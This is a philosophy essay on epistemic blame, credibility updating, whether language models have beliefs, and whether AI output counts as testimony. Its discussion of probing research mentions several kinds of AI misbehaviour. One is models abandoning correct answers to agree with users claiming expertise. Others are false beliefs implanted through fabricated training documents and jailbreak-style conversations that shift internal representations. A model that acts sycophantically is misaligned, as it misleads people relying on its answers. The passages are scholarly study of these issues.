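The philosopher Tim Smartt doubts that any of this is blame. His first objection is that ordinary criticism makes a separate kind of blame unnecessary. He relies on Sinan Dogramaci's view that when people call someone irrational, they warn others not to defer to her and press her to do better.

Boult's *Epistemic Blame as Relationship Modification* (2024) replies to Smartt that the theory was instead meant to explain the difference between judging that someone has reasoned badly and being bothered by it. A critic can call someone irrational, and thereby help everybody else, without being bothered. That difference certainly exists, but it is less clear that explaining it requires a special kind of blame, since people can be bothered by something without blaming anyone for it.

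Adam Piovarchy, in *Scepticism About Epistemic Blame Scepticism*, has a better argument against the claim that evaluation makes epistemic blame redundant. Calling someone callous also puts pressure on him, but nobody concludes that moral blame does nothing. Evaluation would make blame redundant only if it worked equally well and in the same way. People can also say that a man is too irrational to rely on but that they don't blame him for it, which would be puzzling if blame were only a bad evaluation.

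Smartt's second objection is that no existing theory gives epistemic blame a plausible force. If blame depends on anger or frustrated desires, people should feel them whenever someone makes an invalid inference, but mostly they feel nothing. Piovarchy answers that Smartt confuses how often people blame with when blame is fitting. Someone who is sick of politics may feel nothing about the latest scandal, but the politicians involved are still blameworthy. This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that blame is ever fitting for a purely epistemic failing. To show that it is, Piovarchy argues that communities depend on epistemic norms and use blame to teach and uphold them. He thinks this also explains why there is no such thing as office-furniture blame, a problem he believes Brown and Boult have not solved.

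The most difficult case for Boult is the excused person. Heil (2025), in *Trust Reductions, Epistemic Blame, and Preventative Measures*, discusses Daniel Greco's example of a man whose ageing mother sends a great deal of money to an email fraudster claiming to be a Nigerian prince. Her son doesn't blame her, because she is becoming senile, but he will check the next promising investment she mentions. According to Smartt, Boult must say that the son does blame her, because he has trusted her less in response to an epistemic failing.

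Boult denies this. Good epistemic relationships require people to avoid such failings *unless they have an excuse*, so the mother has not fallen short of what the relationship requires, and her son is only being prudent. Boult then asks whether this difference matters, since the son treats her the same way whether he blames her or not. Following Scanlon, he answers that it does, because blame responds to what someone's conduct reveals about how they regard others, even when the practical results are the same. Piovarchy disagrees, arguing in *Epistemic Blame Isn't Relationship Modification* that the theory still cannot separate blameworthy people from excused ones.

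Heil thinks the mistake was to treat reduced trust as blame. German criminal law has punishments, which require culpability, and also measures that protect the public without requiring it. For example, a court can commit someone to a psychiatric hospital because his hallucinations led him to attack people and will probably do so again. Such a measure does not condemn him, though in other cases a court can impose both a measure and a punishment. Heil suggests that lowering trust is a measure of this kind, which protects the shared pool of information from unreliable informants. This fits the case of the mother well, and also Heil's example of Stephen, who consults a fortune-teller before buying shares. His colleague stops taking his financial advice, which she can do whether or not she also blames him.

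Heil's comparison explains why people lower their trust, but it leaves out many of their other responses. Stephen's colleague tells him that his method is terrible, and she would presumably listen if he gave a good reply. If prevention were her only aim, she could warn the rest of the office without saying anything to him. The law's protective measures sometimes aim at rehabilitation, but rehabilitation need not involve debating whether the fortune-teller is reliable.

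Kauppinen's theory avoids the objection about the mother because he never describes reduced trust as blame. Her senility isn't an epistemic excuse in his sense, since it doesn't show that she is trustworthy despite her mistake. While she can still follow the relevant norms, her son can lower her score and talk to her about it. If she loses that ability to the illness, her son should stop scoring her.

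### The same sum for a thermometer

A statistician can give a source a literal credibility score by describing her uncertainty about its reliability with a Beta distribution. The distribution's two parameters, a and b, work roughly as running counts of the source's right and wrong answers. The expected reliability is a/(a + b), so a source with a record of Beta(18, 2) has an expected reliability of 18/20, or 0.90.

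Now the source answers ten more questions and gets five wrong. The density of a Beta distribution at reliability p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). Bayes's rule multiplies this density by the probability of the new results, which is proportional to p^5 × (1−p)^5. This adds five to each parameter and gives Beta(23, 7), so the expected reliability falls to 23/30, or about 0.77. The standard deviation rises slightly, from about 0.065 to 0.076, so the statistician is less certain despite having more data, because the new results fit the old record badly.

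The calculation's only assumptions about the source are that its reliability stays constant and its errors are independent. Estimated reliability falls from 0.90 to 0.77 for a colleague who gets five of ten drug questions wrong, a thermometer that is off by more than half a degree in five of ten readings, or an AI system that gives five wrong answers out of ten.

The statistician also accounts for the circumstances of an error in the same way for a person as for an instrument. If the colleague's five wrong answers all came from one misprinted page, the statistician may decide that they reveal little about the colleague and leave them out. That gives Beta(23, 2), which has a mean of 0.92. But she would also leave out readings from a thermometer that somebody had left on a radiator, so leaving out an error is not the same as accepting an excuse for it.

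### What turns an update into accountability

The calculation covers only the first component of epistemic trust, the readiness to believe what a source says. It leaves out inquiring together and feeling let down. The update would need at least four more things to count as holding the source to account.

Holding a source accountable first requires a norm that applies to the source itself. *Evidence and Epistemic Normativity* (Buckley, 2022), which treats changes in trust as the way people hold one another epistemically accountable, gives the example of a club whose members must come to headquarters on Thursday evenings. Members can follow this rule by checking a calendar, even if a member with misleading evidence about the date sometimes breaks it blamelessly. A colleague can likewise follow a rule about checking sources. A half-degree limit on a thermometer's error can guide the manufacturer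 and the engineer who calibrates it, but not the thermometer. For an AI system, a rule such as "cite only what the source contains" is easy to write, but it is much harder to determine whether the system or only its developer is accountable for following it.

The source must also be able to become aware of the response, even if it never does. Holland may never learn that a philosopher trusts him less, but he could read the article and see why. A hospital's private spreadsheet of error rates can meet this condition for a colleague if someone eventually shows it to her. A thermometer can't become aware of such a record. An AI system can process the spreadsheet as text, but that doesn't mean it is aware of having lost anyone's trust.

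Holding someone to account also requires room for excuses, which means more than leaving out unrepresentative errors. A colleague accused of five errors might reply that two of her answers were correct when she gave them, and that the guidance changed a month later. The person judging her then has to decide whether this is a good point, and may have to change his mind. A technician can raise a similar point on behalf of a thermometer, but then the technician is giving the account.

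Finally, the response must be able to lead the source to do better because it understands what went wrong. Recalibrating a thermometer improves its readings, and retraining may improve an AI system's answers, but so would replacing either with a better model. A colleague who starts checking the guidelines because she noticed that others on the ward no longer take her word is responding to the loss of trust itself. Even if she didn't change, the response would meet this condition because it makes sense to expect her to. The same expectation makes sense for the unreliable trainee but not for the delirious patient.

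### When people see an algorithm make mistakes

In practice, people do not seem to weigh mistakes by humans and machines in the same way. The best-known early evidence comes from five experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015 under the title *Algorithm Aversion*. In some of them, the task was to predict how well business school applicants would do as students. Participants first saw forecasts made by a statistical model, a human, both or neither, and then chose whether to stake their bonus on the model's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

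Anyone who updated only on the two records would have favoured the model, so these participants were responding to something else. They may have expected a machine to be nearly perfect and given up on it when it was not. They may also have expected the human to learn from mistakes and the model to keep repeating them. That second expectation was fairly reasonable for a fixed statistical formula, but it may not carry over to a chatbot that apologises and offers a corrected answer.

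Someone who drops a model after a few bad forecasts but gives a human forecaster another chance has judged the model more harshly. This greater loss of confidence is not stricter accountability, because the person may expect only the human to do better next time.

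## Whether an AI system has beliefs to answer for

Suppose an AI assistant wrongly tells a pharmacist that two drugs are safe together. If it believes this, it has made the kind of mistake a colleague can make, and it might make sense to ask why it thinks so. If it has no beliefs, it has only produced a bad output. Which description is right depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

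Daniel Dennett thought that beliefs are patterns in behaviour. On his view, a system has a belief if people can predict what it will do by treating it as rational and as having that belief. A single reply does not establish much of a pattern. To count as believing that the drug combination is safe, the assistant would also have to, for example, raise no concern about it when reviewing a patient's chart and give a low figure when asked about the chance of a bleed.

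Other philosophers think a belief is an internal state that represents the world and guides what someone does. To believe its claim about the drugs, the assistant would then need a state in its computations that marks the claim as true and helps produce the reply. If the state marked the claim as false and the assistant wrote "safe" because the pharmacist seemed to want that answer, it would not believe what it wrote.

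The most demanding view is that believing something involves a commitment to reasons. Hieronymi's account, on which a believer has settled a question, is close to this. To believe that the drugs are safe, the assistant would have to treat something as evidence that they are, and treat contrary evidence as something it must either answer or accept.

### Sixteen questions about the same patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for beliefs of roughly Dennett's kind. They gave nine language models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked sixteen questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision. From some of the answers they inferred a single number z between 0 and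 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and they used z to predict the other answers. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula was

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(z) means ln(z/(1 − z)) and β is positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely.

Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 20 per cent. It should recommend screening if its instructions are to screen anyone whose chance is above 10 per cent, or if missing a case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test. It should also accept a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise, because the bet is worth 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 point on average. It should decline the bet if a win earns only two points, because the average result is then a loss of 0.4 points. A model with no stable estimate of the patient's risk would give answers that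 are not consistent in this way.

The most capable models gave answers that were consistent with one another. Predictions from z ordered their answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Small models did much worse, and they often required a higher probability before acting when the question described the action as a bet. For the best models, asking only for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of asking all the other questions.

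A risk calculator on a hospital website could pass this test perfectly by computing one probability and converting it into sixteen formats, yet nobody would ask it for its reasons. Dennett's defenders can reply that the calculator's pattern is very narrow. Smolin and Wilder's formula also worked when they fitted it to two of the areas and tested it on the third, which no such calculator could match. That is a good reason to talk about the model's beliefs when predicting what it will do. But z contains only a level of confidence, and a supervisor would ask the pharmacist about the grounds for that confidence. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

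It's also unclear what exactly has the belief. In a further experiment on two models, Smolin and Wilder had each model reason about a case several times and then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So the hospital's assistant could believe that the drugs are safe in one conversation and doubt it in another, even though the software and the question are the same. Some researchers would attribute the belief to a character that the model is playing, rather than to the software or the conversation. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) takes up this idea.

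### Four conditions for a belief inside a model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. Economists find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can see everything that happens inside a model, which they can't do with a person.

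A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list through many layers before predicting the next word. A probe is a small, separate program that reads the activations but not the text, and classifies the statement as true or false. The simplest kind computes

Pr(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where h is the list of activations for the statement, μ is the average list, w is a set of weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, and statements that lie further along it count as more likely to be true.

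Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling what a probe finds a belief. All four are matters of degree.

| Condition | What it requires | A test on the drug claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer. | Train a probe on some settled facts about drugs and check it on others. |
| Coherence | It respects logic and survives rewording. | Check that "safe together" and "not safe together" get opposite results, and that naming the drugs in the other order changes nothing. |
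| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for different subjects. | Train a probe on statements about cities and try it on drugs. |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output. | Alter the activations so that the claim reads as false, and see whether the advice changes. |

An accurate probe may be detecting something other than truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that were right more than 80 per cent of the time about common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. Coherence alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth either, since "most Westerners believe this" may follow nearly the same logical pattern as "this is true".

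Uniformity differs from the other three because it mainly helps the researcher, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge. If the pharmacist's brain stored beliefs about drugs and beliefs about cities in completely different ways, she would still have to answer for both.

### What the probes have found

Part of the negation problem comes from probing a model's layers too early. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of several small models and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. In a 32-layer model, probes for simple sentences about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4, but they scored close to 0 on negated sentences up to layer 10. Probes in the middle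 layers handled both kinds. For arithmetic and for counting cities in a list, probes could detect truth only in much later layers, and they carried over less well. The evidence is therefore strongest for facts that a model can recall, which may not include whether two drugs are safe together for a particular patient.

The best recent evidence on coherence comes from *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026), a study of twelve models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It used a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither, and measured how far the resulting probabilities departed from the rules of a three-valued probability theory. The typical distance was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject.

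Dies and colleagues also measured how well each belief holds up alongside the model's other beliefs. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes the belief about Oslo more fragile. Their stability score is the share of other statements the model doesn't reject that leave the belief above a threshold when taken as given. If the belief stays above the threshold for 142 of 200 such statements, its stability is 0.71. That was the typical score for statements about what drugs treat, compared with 0.88 for the locations of cities. Among beliefs with the same initial probability, the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in 83.3 per cent of the combinations of model and subject. One weakness is that the probe can classify a statement as believed when its probability of being true is only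 a little over a third.

The representation of truth that best satisfies uniformity seems to fail the test of use. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe for one kind generally worked well on the others, but it almost completely failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A single probe trained on every kind of statement worked on all of them, so there is a general truth direction. But pushing the model's activations along that direction made its answers slightly worse, while pushing along a direction specific to one subject made it more confident of the correct answers. The model may instead rely on several narrower representations, which would make researchers' work harder but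 wouldn't show that it has no beliefs.

These representations can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers fed a model pre-written conversations that involved role-play or attempts to get around its safeguards. The model's representations of general facts stayed roughly the same, but its representations for questions about the conversation's topic reversed, so the probe classified factual answers as non-factual. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether belief requires stability over time. Accountability requires some stability, because a person who has changed her mind since yesterday can still be asked what changed it.

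There is much less evidence that models hold beliefs for reasons. Researchers can implant false beliefs by training a model on invented documents that take the falsehood for granted. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that this works considerably better when the documents are consistent and state the claim directly, but that making them look credible has little effect. Anyone who believes things for reasons ought to care whether a claim about drugs comes from a regulator or an anonymous website. Repetition influences people too, but a pharmacist who noticed that she believed something only because she had heard it often would have a reason to check it.

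### Somewhere to test a claim

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models have no beliefs. They describe text generation as a random walk in which the model computes a probability for each possible next word, picks one and repeats. True and false sentences are different paths of the same walk. They list seven differences between human and machine judgement, including that models have no causal understanding, no goals and no way of monitoring their own uncertainty. They conclude that in generative systems "there is no internal locus where claims can be tested, withdrawn, or defended". If they are right, it is pointless to ask an assistant to account for its reply, because nothing in it could treat the question as a request for reasons.

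Herrmann and Levinstein think that people who argue this way confuse what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth at least some of the time because it helps them reproduce. Similarly, keeping track of which claims about drugs are true may help a model predict text about drugs. The probing results support their view, since models separate true statements from false ones internally. Ying and colleagues' steering result gives some support to the other side, because a model could represent the difference and make little use of it.

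The claim that models can't monitor their uncertainty is also too strong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that a model's "I'm not sure" is only a form of words. But in Smolin and Wilder's tests, the probabilities the best models stated were a good guide to their decisions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that people can withhold judgement while a model must always produce an output. But that output can be "I don't know".

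Many current assistants can also search for documents, run code and revise a draft before anyone sees it. Such an assistant could write that the combination is safe according to the guideline, open the guideline, find no such statement and delete the claim. This looks like testing a claim and withdrawing it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that adding search and other tools makes a system "more convincing rather than more knowing", because the part that generates the text still works the same way. But opening a reference book doesn't change how a pharmacist's brain works either. In describing human judgement, they credit the world, other people and institutions with correcting errors. It's hard to see why the guideline should count as a correction for the pharmacist and not for the assistant.

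The more serious doubt is whether the assistant withdraws claims for good reasons. Suppose it has correctly warned the pharmacist that two drugs are dangerous together. She could paste in a new trial that found no interaction, or she could reply that she has a doctorate and disagrees. Only the trial would be a strong reason to back down. Ying and colleagues built their test of agreeable lying from cases in which a model dropped its original answer after a user claimed expertise and stated a different one. *Epistemological Fault Lines* argues that a model cannot withdraw a claim, but in these cases the model withdrew one too easily. Similarly, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that beliefs researchers set up through the prompt did not withstand several rounds of push-back. Dropping those beliefs was the right result because they were false, but it doesn't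 show that the model dropped them for that reason.

We would learn more about accountability from an experiment comparing how an assistant responds to good objections and to equally forceful bad ones than from another truth probe. If the assistant gave up its claims equally often in response to both, then even if it apologised gracefully, it would not be testing those claims against the objections.

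Withdrawals also tend not to last. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a standard model starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. Unless the product stores notes or the developer retrains the model, the next pharmacist can get the same false citation.

### Rules for what an AI should believe

Some writers propose rules for AI belief without waiting for this dispute to end. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, define belief by what it does: a system that believes something tends to reason and act as if it were true. They think that little would be lost by talking about "belief-like states" instead. They suggest taking four questions from the ethics of human belief and asking them about AI:

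- Can a belief wrong the person it is about, even if nobody acts on it?
- Can a system owe it to someone to believe them?
- Should a system need more evidence when more is at stake?
- Who is morally responsible for what a system believes?

They illustrate the first question with COMPAS, an algorithm that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. It gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanours, and a score of 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man with two armed robberies and an attempted one. One of the two authors finds it intuitive that the score itself wronged Borden, but the other does not share that intuition for a case where nobody had learned of the score or acted on it.

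Ma and Valton's question about stakes bears most directly on the drug case. They think an algorithm should need stronger evidence to conclude that a patient has a life-threatening cancer than to conclude that he has flu. By the same reasoning, the assistant should need strong evidence to conclude that a drug combination is safe when a mistake could cause a fatal bleed. Many philosophers would object that the stakes affect only what the assistant should recommend, and that the probability of a bleed is the same however bad a bleed would be. In practice, the two views could lead to much the same system, since on either view an engineer would set a stricter threshold for calling the combination "safe".

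Ma and Valton also speculate that future systems might be *more* responsible for their beliefs than people are. They would have better memories and make fewer reasoning errors, and they might have more voluntary control over what they believe, for instance because they could delete information. If Hieronymi is right, the point about control is backwards. Deleting a record is like taking a pill to forget a friend's betrayal, and a system that could adopt any claim on request would not be settling whether the claim was true. For now, Ma and Valton hold the designers or deployers responsible.

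In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) proposes a written constitution for how AI systems weigh evidence and express confidence, modeled on the ethical principles that some developers already use in training. He takes no position on whether the systems believe anything. His main example is how they treat sources. In a preregistered study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of an argument about national security at an average of 0.64 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to College Republicans, and 0.36 when the prompt attributed the same text to the anti-war group CODEPINK. For an argument about civil rights, the scores were 0.72 and 0.74. A fixed preference for one group over the other can't explain both results. Loi suggests that the system lowers its rating when an argument doesn't fit the positions it associates with the source, an explanation he regards as supported but not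 proven.

Loi prefers a "Liberal" constitution, which lets AI systems consider who is making a claim as long as they do it openly and apply the same rules to every side. Most claims that reach an AI system are testimony, so their source is evidence. If an environmental group concedes that nuclear power has benefits, that may be stronger evidence than the same statement from a reactor manufacturer. Loi thinks the "Platonic" approach, which requires systems to ignore the source, suits claims that a system can check directly, such as a proof.

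These proposals read as if addressed to the systems, but a rule is a norm for a system only if it can guide the system itself, as the Thursday rule guides the members of Buckley's club. A model can process the text of a constitution, and training on the text may improve its ratings. In an earlier audit, though, Loi found that one model endorsed opposite rules at the end of different conversations, writing in one that an argument's strength should not depend on who makes it and in another that considering the source is important. People contradict themselves too, but when someone points it out, they can pick a rule and stick to it the following week. Usually only the developer can make a model's choice carry over to its next conversation.

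So for now both sets of rules work mainly as design standards for developers. This matters little for Loi's argument, which never relied on real beliefs, but it changes Ma and Valton's proposal more. If an algorithm that assesses reports of domestic abuse ought to give more weight to what victims say, but only its developer can make it do so, then the victims' claim is against the developer.

### Reliable but not accountable

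The epistemologist Michael Williams, in *Problems of Knowledge* (2001) and later work, holds that being a knower means being accountable for what one believes. He thinks justification works by default and challenge, so people don't need to have reasons ready for everything they know. They are often entitled to a belief without having done anything to earn it. If someone raises a real reason for doubt, the believer has to answer it or give the belief up, but if a challenger has no reason for doubting, the believer can ask for one before answering.

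His opponents are reliabilists, who think, roughly, that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Keith Lehrer invented a case to test their view. A surgeon secretly gives a man called Truetemp an implant that produces accurate thoughts about the temperature. Truetemp has no idea why he has these thoughts and never checks them. A simple reliabilist has to say that Truetemp knows it is 104 degrees. Lehrer thought he doesn't, and on Williams's thesis a reason is that Truetemp would have nothing to say if someone questioned him.

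The standard objection is that dogs and toddlers seem to know many things and aren't accountable for any of them. Williams could reply that this is knowledge in a looser sense, but that would make his thesis partly a decision about how to use the word "knowledge". His thesis is most convincing for people whom others rely on for answers, such as pharmacists.

The thesis also concerns knowledge rather than belief. Even if the assistant can't be accountable, it could still have beliefs, either in Dennett's sense or as internal states that guide its output, but it would lack the standing of someone who knows.

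Suppose the assistant that answers 999 of every 1,000 drug questions correctly can't respond to challenges. If Williams is right, it doesn't know that the two drugs are safe. The pharmacist can still know it by using the assistant, just as someone can know a patient's temperature by reading a thermometer. But if the nurse on the ward says that this patient has kidney failure and asks whether that makes a difference, the assistant's record doesn't help, and the pharmacist needs to find out what the answer was based on.

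Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AI systems believe or know anything. They argue that accuracy alone doesn't justify relying on a particular answer. The system must also make clear the limits of its competence, let users inspect and contest what it produces, and give weight to users' own knowledge. Citations are not enough if users can't tell whether each source supports the claim it is cited for.

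A less reliable system that meets these conditions could be safer to buy. Suppose it gets five answers in 1,000 wrong but links every claim to the relevant passage, and pharmacists who read the passages catch nine errors out of ten. On average, half an error per 1,000 answers would then reach the ward, compared with one from the more accurate system if nobody can catch its mistakes. If the pharmacists don't read the passages, all five errors would reach the ward.

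## Whether an AI system can assert or testify

When the nurse asks whether kidney failure makes a difference, she is holding the pharmacist to the assertion that the drugs are safe together. The assistant's reply used nearly the same words. If that reply was also an assertion, and gave the pharmacist a reason to believe it, then it was testimony, and it would make sense to hold the assistant to it too. Whether the assistant has beliefs doesn't settle this, because liars assert things they don't believe.

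### Brandom's scorekeepers

Most of this debate draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who set out his theory of assertion in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He thinks sentences get their meaning from a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. As Horty explains in his review of *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons*, an opponent can challenge a speaker's claim with reasons against it, and the speaker must respond to maintain it.

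Someone who says that a wire is pure copper also commits herself to accepting that it conducts electricity and denying that it is pure aluminium. Brandom thinks that to grasp the meaning of "copper" is to know what follows from calling something copper and what that rules out. A speaker can say that a wire is both pure copper and pure aluminium, but she is wrong to do so because no wire can be both.

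People keep track of what a speaker has committed herself to and what she is entitled to claim, which Brandom calls "deontic scorekeeping". When hearers treat her words as an assertion, they change her score by taking her to be committed to the claim and its consequences. They also take her to be entitled to the claim until someone gives a reason for doubt, as in Williams's model of default and challenge. They may then repeat the claim on her authority, so the nurse can tell a doctor that the pharmacist said the drugs are safe, and refer him to the pharmacist if he objects.

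A speaker can also commit herself to more than she is entitled to. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies this idea to language models. If the text reads "safe" when the evidence supports only "no interaction in the studies so far", readers will use the stronger claim as a premise, and the error will spread through reasoning that its source never has to answer for.

Brandom has two well-known examples of words that fall short of assertion. In the first, a parrot has learned to reliably squawk "That is red!" when it sees something red, but it can't conclude that the thing is coloured or rule out that it is green. Brandom describes the parrot as at most a measuring instrument. In the second, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but she doesn't grab her favourite toy and run, so she doesn't really mean what she says.

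### An argument for a testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, compare AI systems to the parrot. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To assert something is to perform an act for which one is responsible, and which one may have to defend.
2. Only a moral agent can bear that responsibility.
3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. So machines cannot assert anything.
5. Testimony requires assertion, so machines cannot testify.
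6. Output that is not testimony can support a belief only as an instrument's reading does, through a person who takes responsibility for relying on it.
7. So "the AI said so" justifies a belief only if some person answers for the output.

They call this problem a testimony gap, by analogy with the responsibility gap. They say the output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it, but that it may be unfair to make someone vouch for claims she cannot check. They think people overlook the gap because somebody has usually vouched for a machine before anyone else relies on it. They also think that some familiar worries about responsibility are really about testimony. For example, an army might use AI only to list targets, which soldiers then attack as a matter of routine. This is hardly better than letting the AI fire the weapons.

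For premise 3, Sparrow and Flenady rely mainly on a near consensus among writers on AI ethics. Sparrow's own reason is that ideas such as remorse and punishment make sense only for beings with expressive faces and bodies. Nobody could tell whether something that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse or was merely irritated by the consequences of its actions. Sparrow and Flenady say that any other reason for denying moral agency to machines would serve their argument equally well.

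Critics would reject different steps:

- **Premise 1.** Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), want to revise theories of assertion that philosophers built around human beings. They could reject the premise if "responsible" means responsible in the way a human speaker is.
- **Premise 2.** Anyone who separates epistemic from moral accountability, as Kauppinen does, has reason to doubt it. So does Marchettoni (2025), who argues in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* that an AI system can take part in reasoning if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons.
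- **Premise 5.** Ori Freiman proposes a category of "AI-testimony" that doesn't require the machine to assert anything.
- **Premise 6.** Reliabilists would say that a dependable source can justify a belief whether or not anyone answers for it. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, accepts that present systems probably can't testify, but thinks we can often decide when to rely on them by treating them as if they could.

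### What the parrot's squawk is worth

Sparrow and Flenady write that the statements of machines, in and of themselves, give us no reason to believe anything. Taken literally, this is not true even of the parrot's squawks. Suppose the parrot sees 1,000 things, 100 of them red, and squawks at 95 of the red things and, by mistake, at 9 of the others. Then 95 of its 104 squawks are correct, so a squawk raises the probability that a thing is red from 10 per cent to about 91 per cent. Brandom concedes in a footnote that we can infer from the squawk that something red is in front of the parrot, because the two reliably occur together.

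Sparrow and Flenady can reply that the listener's belief rests on her own judgement about the parrot. But someone also has to infer fire from smoke, and smoke is still a reason to believe there is a fire. Sparrow and Flenady also allow that a person with a record of sound judgement may vouch for a machine simply because she has observed it to be reliable. So the output is worthless only to people who don't know how it relates to the facts, and the same is true of a reading from an uncalibrated thermometer.

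Premise 6 is right about who has to answer, though. When the nurse concludes from a thermometer that a patient's temperature is 39 degrees, she can draw the same further conclusions as if a doctor had told her. But if someone challenges her, she can't refer them to the thermometer as she could to the doctor, so she has to defend her own inference, perhaps by explaining when she last checked the instrument.

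Language models are also unusual instruments. A thermometer measures one quantity on a scale its maker chose, whereas a language model can generate a sentence about anything, and the reader uses her knowledge of English to work out which fact the sentence is supposed to match. Even if the model answers 999 of every 1,000 drug questions correctly, she learns little from that about how well it will answer questions on employment law.

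*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) proposes that language models inherit the products of human testimony but not anyone's standing as a testifier. That testimony supports their output only if the corrections people made survive the training. The paper predicts that broad patterns will survive more consistently than exact quotations, the sources of claims, and the reasons people later found for doubting them. The assistant's false citation is the kind of error this account would predict, because the model learned how pharmacists cite guidelines but did not retain which guideline contains which sentence.

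### Beyond the parrot

In a footnote, Sparrow and Flenady admit that ChatGPT could already report, at least sometimes, that red things are coloured and can't also be green, which the parrot cannot do on Brandom's account. But they argue that ChatGPT may not have the concept "red", because it cannot stop when a light turns red or be held responsible for failing to stop.

The first part of that reply is out of date for systems that act through tools. A hospital could connect an assistant to its prescribing software so that it warns about a dangerous drug combination, blocks the order and messages the ward, like the child who shouts "fire" and then runs. If the assistant gave the warning but then ordered both drugs anyway, its words and actions would conflict in the way Brandom has in mind. We can test for that conflict, and some language models' grasp of a concept can now extend to action.

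*Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* draws on Brandom and on Wittgenstein's remarks about rules to raise a deeper objection, that the system may only conform to rules and never follow them. Any finite stretch of behaviour fits many different rules, so a regular pattern can't by itself show which way of continuing would be a mistake. But Brandom answers that people hold one another to rules. Users hold assistants to rules all the time too, for instance when they complain about a false citation.

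*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that this assessment must be mutual. An assistant can do some of it, such as pointing out that a user has contradicted himself. But Brandom thinks a speaker's standing depends on being recognised by people whose authority the speaker also recognises. In his example, a chess player counts as good only if the players he considers good say so. Few users think their standing depends on how a chatbot assesses them.

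Marchettoni may still be right that playing the game is enough, but it is unclear what playing it involves. Capable assistants come fairly close if they only have to make the right moves, but may not if they must also have something to lose. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn defend such a requirement, holding that asserters must be open to sanction.

### Two kinds of responsibility

The second part of the reply about the red light was that nobody can hold ChatGPT responsible. Once a system can draw the inferences and act on them, the case against machine assertion depends almost entirely on that claim.

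When philosophers deny that machines are moral agents, they usually have in mind guilt, punishment and responsibility for harm. Brandom requires a more modest responsibility of speakers, who must justify a claim when challenged and lose their entitlement to it if they can't. Sparrow and Flenady connect the two by pointing out that people feel shame about missing an obvious detail, and that professionals can face punishment for egregious errors. These examples show that moral and epistemic responsibility often go together in adult humans, but not that epistemic responsibility requires moral responsibility.

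Suppose a four-year-old tells her father that her brother has fallen into the pond. She has given him testimony, even though she isn't a full moral agent and nobody would punish her for an honest mistake. He can ask her what she saw, and if her brother walks in from the kitchen, she can take back what she said. Unlike Brandom's two-year-old, she understands what follows from her words. Premise 2 therefore seems false as it stands.

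Sparrow and Flenady could say that the girl counts as a speaker because adults are raising her to take full responsibility later. That may be so, but this reply weakens the requirement, so they would need a new argument that no machine can meet the weaker version.

Premise 2 would be much more plausible if it said instead that only something accountable for the epistemic quality of its claims can make assertions. But premise 3 would then have to say that machines can't be accountable in this way, which is what the argument was supposed to establish, and the consensus about moral agency wouldn't support that premise. The original argument still works for those who believe that people can stand behind their words only if they can feel remorse.

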